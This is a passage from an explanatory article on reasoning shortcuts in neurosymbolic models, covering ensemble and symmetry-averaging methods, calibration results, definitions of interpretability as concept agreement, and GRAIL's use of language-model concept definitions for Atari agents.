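One reason is that most extractors give each concept its own probability and multiply them. Consider XOR with separate processing, where the only shortcut flips both digits. For an image of 1 followed by 0, the model should give 10 and 01 a probability of one half each. But if each digit has a probability of one half of being 1, multiplying gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 a quarter each, so the correct XOR answer gets a probability of only one half. Training therefore favours a confident choice of one reading over an even split.

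BEARS, a method from 2024, avoids this by training several extractors and averaging their probabilities. An extra term in the loss rewards the extractors for finding different concepts that fit the data. Their outputs should differ on concepts that the data leave open, such as pedestrian and red light, and agree on those the data determine. Five to ten extractors are enough in practice, according to the survey. A later method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model, which can represent the dependence between concepts because it fills them in step by step.

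Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, argue that symmetry determines the right probabilities. The only distribution over an orbit that no relabelling changes is the uniform one, which gives each of the orbit's m descriptions probability 1/m.

An ordinary model can be turned into one with these probabilities by averaging over the group G of relabellings that preserve the answer:

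p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) × (sum over g in G of p(g⁻¹c | x))

Suppose the answer is the same for the digits 3, 4 and 5, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Averaging over the six orderings gives each digit a probability of one third. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the prediction does not change.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested this on images of the digits 0 to 5. The training answers distinguished only three groups, 0, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, so only 0 is identifiable. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

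| Method | Models trained | Passes through the data | Calibration error, digits 1 to 5 | Calibration error, digit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 4 | 0.588 | 0.002 |
| Averaged over the group | 1 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 40 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 0.102 | 0.007 |

All four predicted the group with more than 99% accuracy. A version of BEARS with stronger pressure to disagree did worse, with a calibration error of 0.185 and 68% accuracy on the groups.

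The low error of the averaged model is almost guaranteed. If the digits are about equally common, a model that always gives 1 and 2 a probability of one half each will be right half the time, matching the probability it gives. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf supplied the correct group, as they acknowledge, so the comparison shows the value of knowing the symmetry but doesn't test whether a method can discover it.

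The argument for the uniform distribution is sound once someone has chosen the group G, but the resulting probabilities depend on that choice. In the driving example, three combinations mean "stop". If G contains every reordering of those three, the model's probability of a pedestrian is two thirds in every scene that requires a stop. If G contains only the exchange of the two names, the probability is one half when the model reports a single hazard and 1 when it reports both. The right group depends on which mistakes the extractor could have learned.

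Outside knowledge can also break the symmetry. A developer who knows that red lights are much more common than pedestrians has a reason to prefer one way of naming the concepts, just as a statistician can use unequal priors to label the components of a mixture.

Averaging also discards information that summaries ignoring labels would keep, namely which images show the same digit. It gives every image of a 3, 4 or 5 the same probabilities, even if the original model could tell the three apart and had only mixed up their names. A developer should keep the original model, since a few labels might be enough to rename its concepts.

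### Requesting the label that settles the matter

Uncertainty helps decide which examples to ask people to label. Suppose a model averages a correct extractor with one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. On a clear road, or when both hazards are present, the two extractors agree, so a label would not help choose between them. When only a red light is present, the average gives each concept a probability of one half, and a single label is enough to identify the correct extractor.

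An ordinary model might be equally confident about all of these images, so its confidence would not help the developer choose among them. The survey reports that selecting labels by BEARS's uncertainty works better than by an ordinary model's.

Until it receives the label, the model can act on any conclusion that holds under all the remaining readings. Under the ordinary traffic rule, both readings of a single hazard mean "stop", so the uncertainty doesn't affect the action. Under the emergency rule, the two readings lead to different actions, and the ambulance should stop if the model cannot determine which is right. This protects pedestrians, but the ambulance would also wait at red lights with nobody in the road, which the emergency rule was meant to prevent.

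This caution works only if the model's candidate readings include the correct one. If every extractor in an ensemble has learned the same shortcut, their averaged output will have high confidence and the software will not request a label.

### Interpretability as agreement with a user

Some researchers now make agreement on concepts part of what it means for a model to be interpretable. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from a test with two routes to an answer. One can run the model and translate its output into the user's terms, or translate the input into the user's terms and let the user work out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes always give the same result:

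τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

where m is the model, h is the user's own reasoning and τ is the translation.

If we check only whether a user can predict driving decisions from images, a car that swaps the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" passes. The user sees either one and expects the car to stop, and it does. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say in their 2026 position paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, that being able to predict a model's output is essential but not enough. They add that the model should use only the information its task requires, reason in a way the user can follow, and have concepts that mean the same as the user's. For example, its "red" should apply to the same objects as the user's "red".

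*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), makes agreement on concepts its first premise and gives a way to test it. Any change to an object that raises the user's score for a concept should also raise the model's score for it. If someone enlarges an apple in a picture, the user and the model should both give it a higher score for "size". Their scores can rise by different amounts, because people also use different scales from one another.

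This test would catch the swap in the driving example. Adding a pedestrian to a picture of an empty road raises the user's "pedestrian" score but the faulty extractor's "red light" score. However, someone has to make the edited pictures and know how the user would judge them. The definitions make the goal more precise but don't supply these judgements.

Barbiero and colleagues also warn that penalising disagreement during training encourages agreement only locally. They propose guaranteeing the conditions by building them into the model's architecture. For a concept like "pedestrian", such a guarantee can only be as good as the examples or definition that someone supplies.

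### Language models as stand-in annotators

Because human judgements are expensive, some researchers use judgements from language models instead. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that play Atari games by logical rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". A small neural network uses the relative positions of two objects to judge how well "left of" describes them. If the agent learns only from the game's rewards, nothing prevents it from swapping the meanings of "left" and "right".

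GRAIL has a language model write a short program that defines each concept. During training, it compares the agent's version with this stand-in definition at 2,401 relative positions and penalises differences. The penalty can fade as training goes on, so that the agent can adapt the concept to the game. The table gives average scores over three training runs in simplified games without enemies:

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
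|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from rewards alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, the definitions and rewards together nearly matched the experts, but neither was enough alone. In Seaquest, learning from rewards alone did about as well as GRAIL, so a good score there is not evidence that the concepts have the right names.

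The stand-ins had ambiguities of their own. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" has to mean left of it and on the same platform. GPT-4o's definition covered nearly the whole width of the floor but too little of its height, while Claude Sonnet 4's covered nearly all the height but stopped too close to the ladder. Both were older models, and newer ones might write better definitions. But the word "left" does not specify whether the platform matters, so even a model with a perfect grasp of English would need to get part of the meaning from the game or its designer.

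In one set of Kangaroo runs, the agent's results improved as its concepts moved away from the stand-in definitions. Shindo and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent needs to adapt the concepts. The stand-in definitions seem most useful for distinguishing left from right, while the agent learns the details from rewards. Rewards can also distort a concept. Some agents applied "left of the ladder" to a ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, where the reward was highest. Shindo and colleagues judged the meanings by inspecting maps of where each concept applied, and did not measure agreement with human labels. They also did not test what happens when a stand-in definition is wrong.

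Language models can also learn something like a reasoning shortcut. The survey cites a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which models had to invent concepts and write programs that used them. The programs were highly accurate, but some of the concepts had little connection to the input. A developer who used correct answers to check a language model annotator would repeat the mistake of treating accuracy as evidence that the concepts are right.

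### Whose meaning, and on which cases

Human annotators can disagree because one of them makes a mistake or because they mean different things. For example, one annotator may count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian while another does not. A majority vote will reduce careless errors, but it cannot show which definition is right for the traffic rule. If such people appear in 4% of the images and the two annotators each label half, 2% of the labels will be wrong whichever definition is right. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular user, which makes the choice of definition explicit. Here, the annotators should use the same definition as whoever wrote the traffic rule.

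The developer can run the rules on the annotations to check whether they produce the recorded actions. This check would have exposed the faulty labels for left turns in the dashcam data, but it cannot reveal an error that leaves the action unchanged, such as marking a pedestrian as a red light.

Barbiero and colleagues stress that agreement on the training cases doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, far too many to check. (They say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that number is around 10⁸⁰.) They propose checking the model's reasoning on a small set of concepts instead of on every image. This works only if images with the same reported concepts also look alike to the user in the ways that matter. If an extractor reports every hazard as a red light, we can't infer anything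 about images of pedestrians from a successful check on an image of a red light.

Random testing can put an upper bound on the error rate. If an extractor agrees with the user on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the developer can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.3% of similar images. But suppose only one image in 2,000 shows a pedestrian without a red light. A sample of 1,000 then has a 61% chance of containing none, so an extractor that gets every such scene wrong could still pass. Testing each combination that a future rule might treat differently is safer. With 300 images of lone pedestrians and no errors, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate on such scenes is below 1%.
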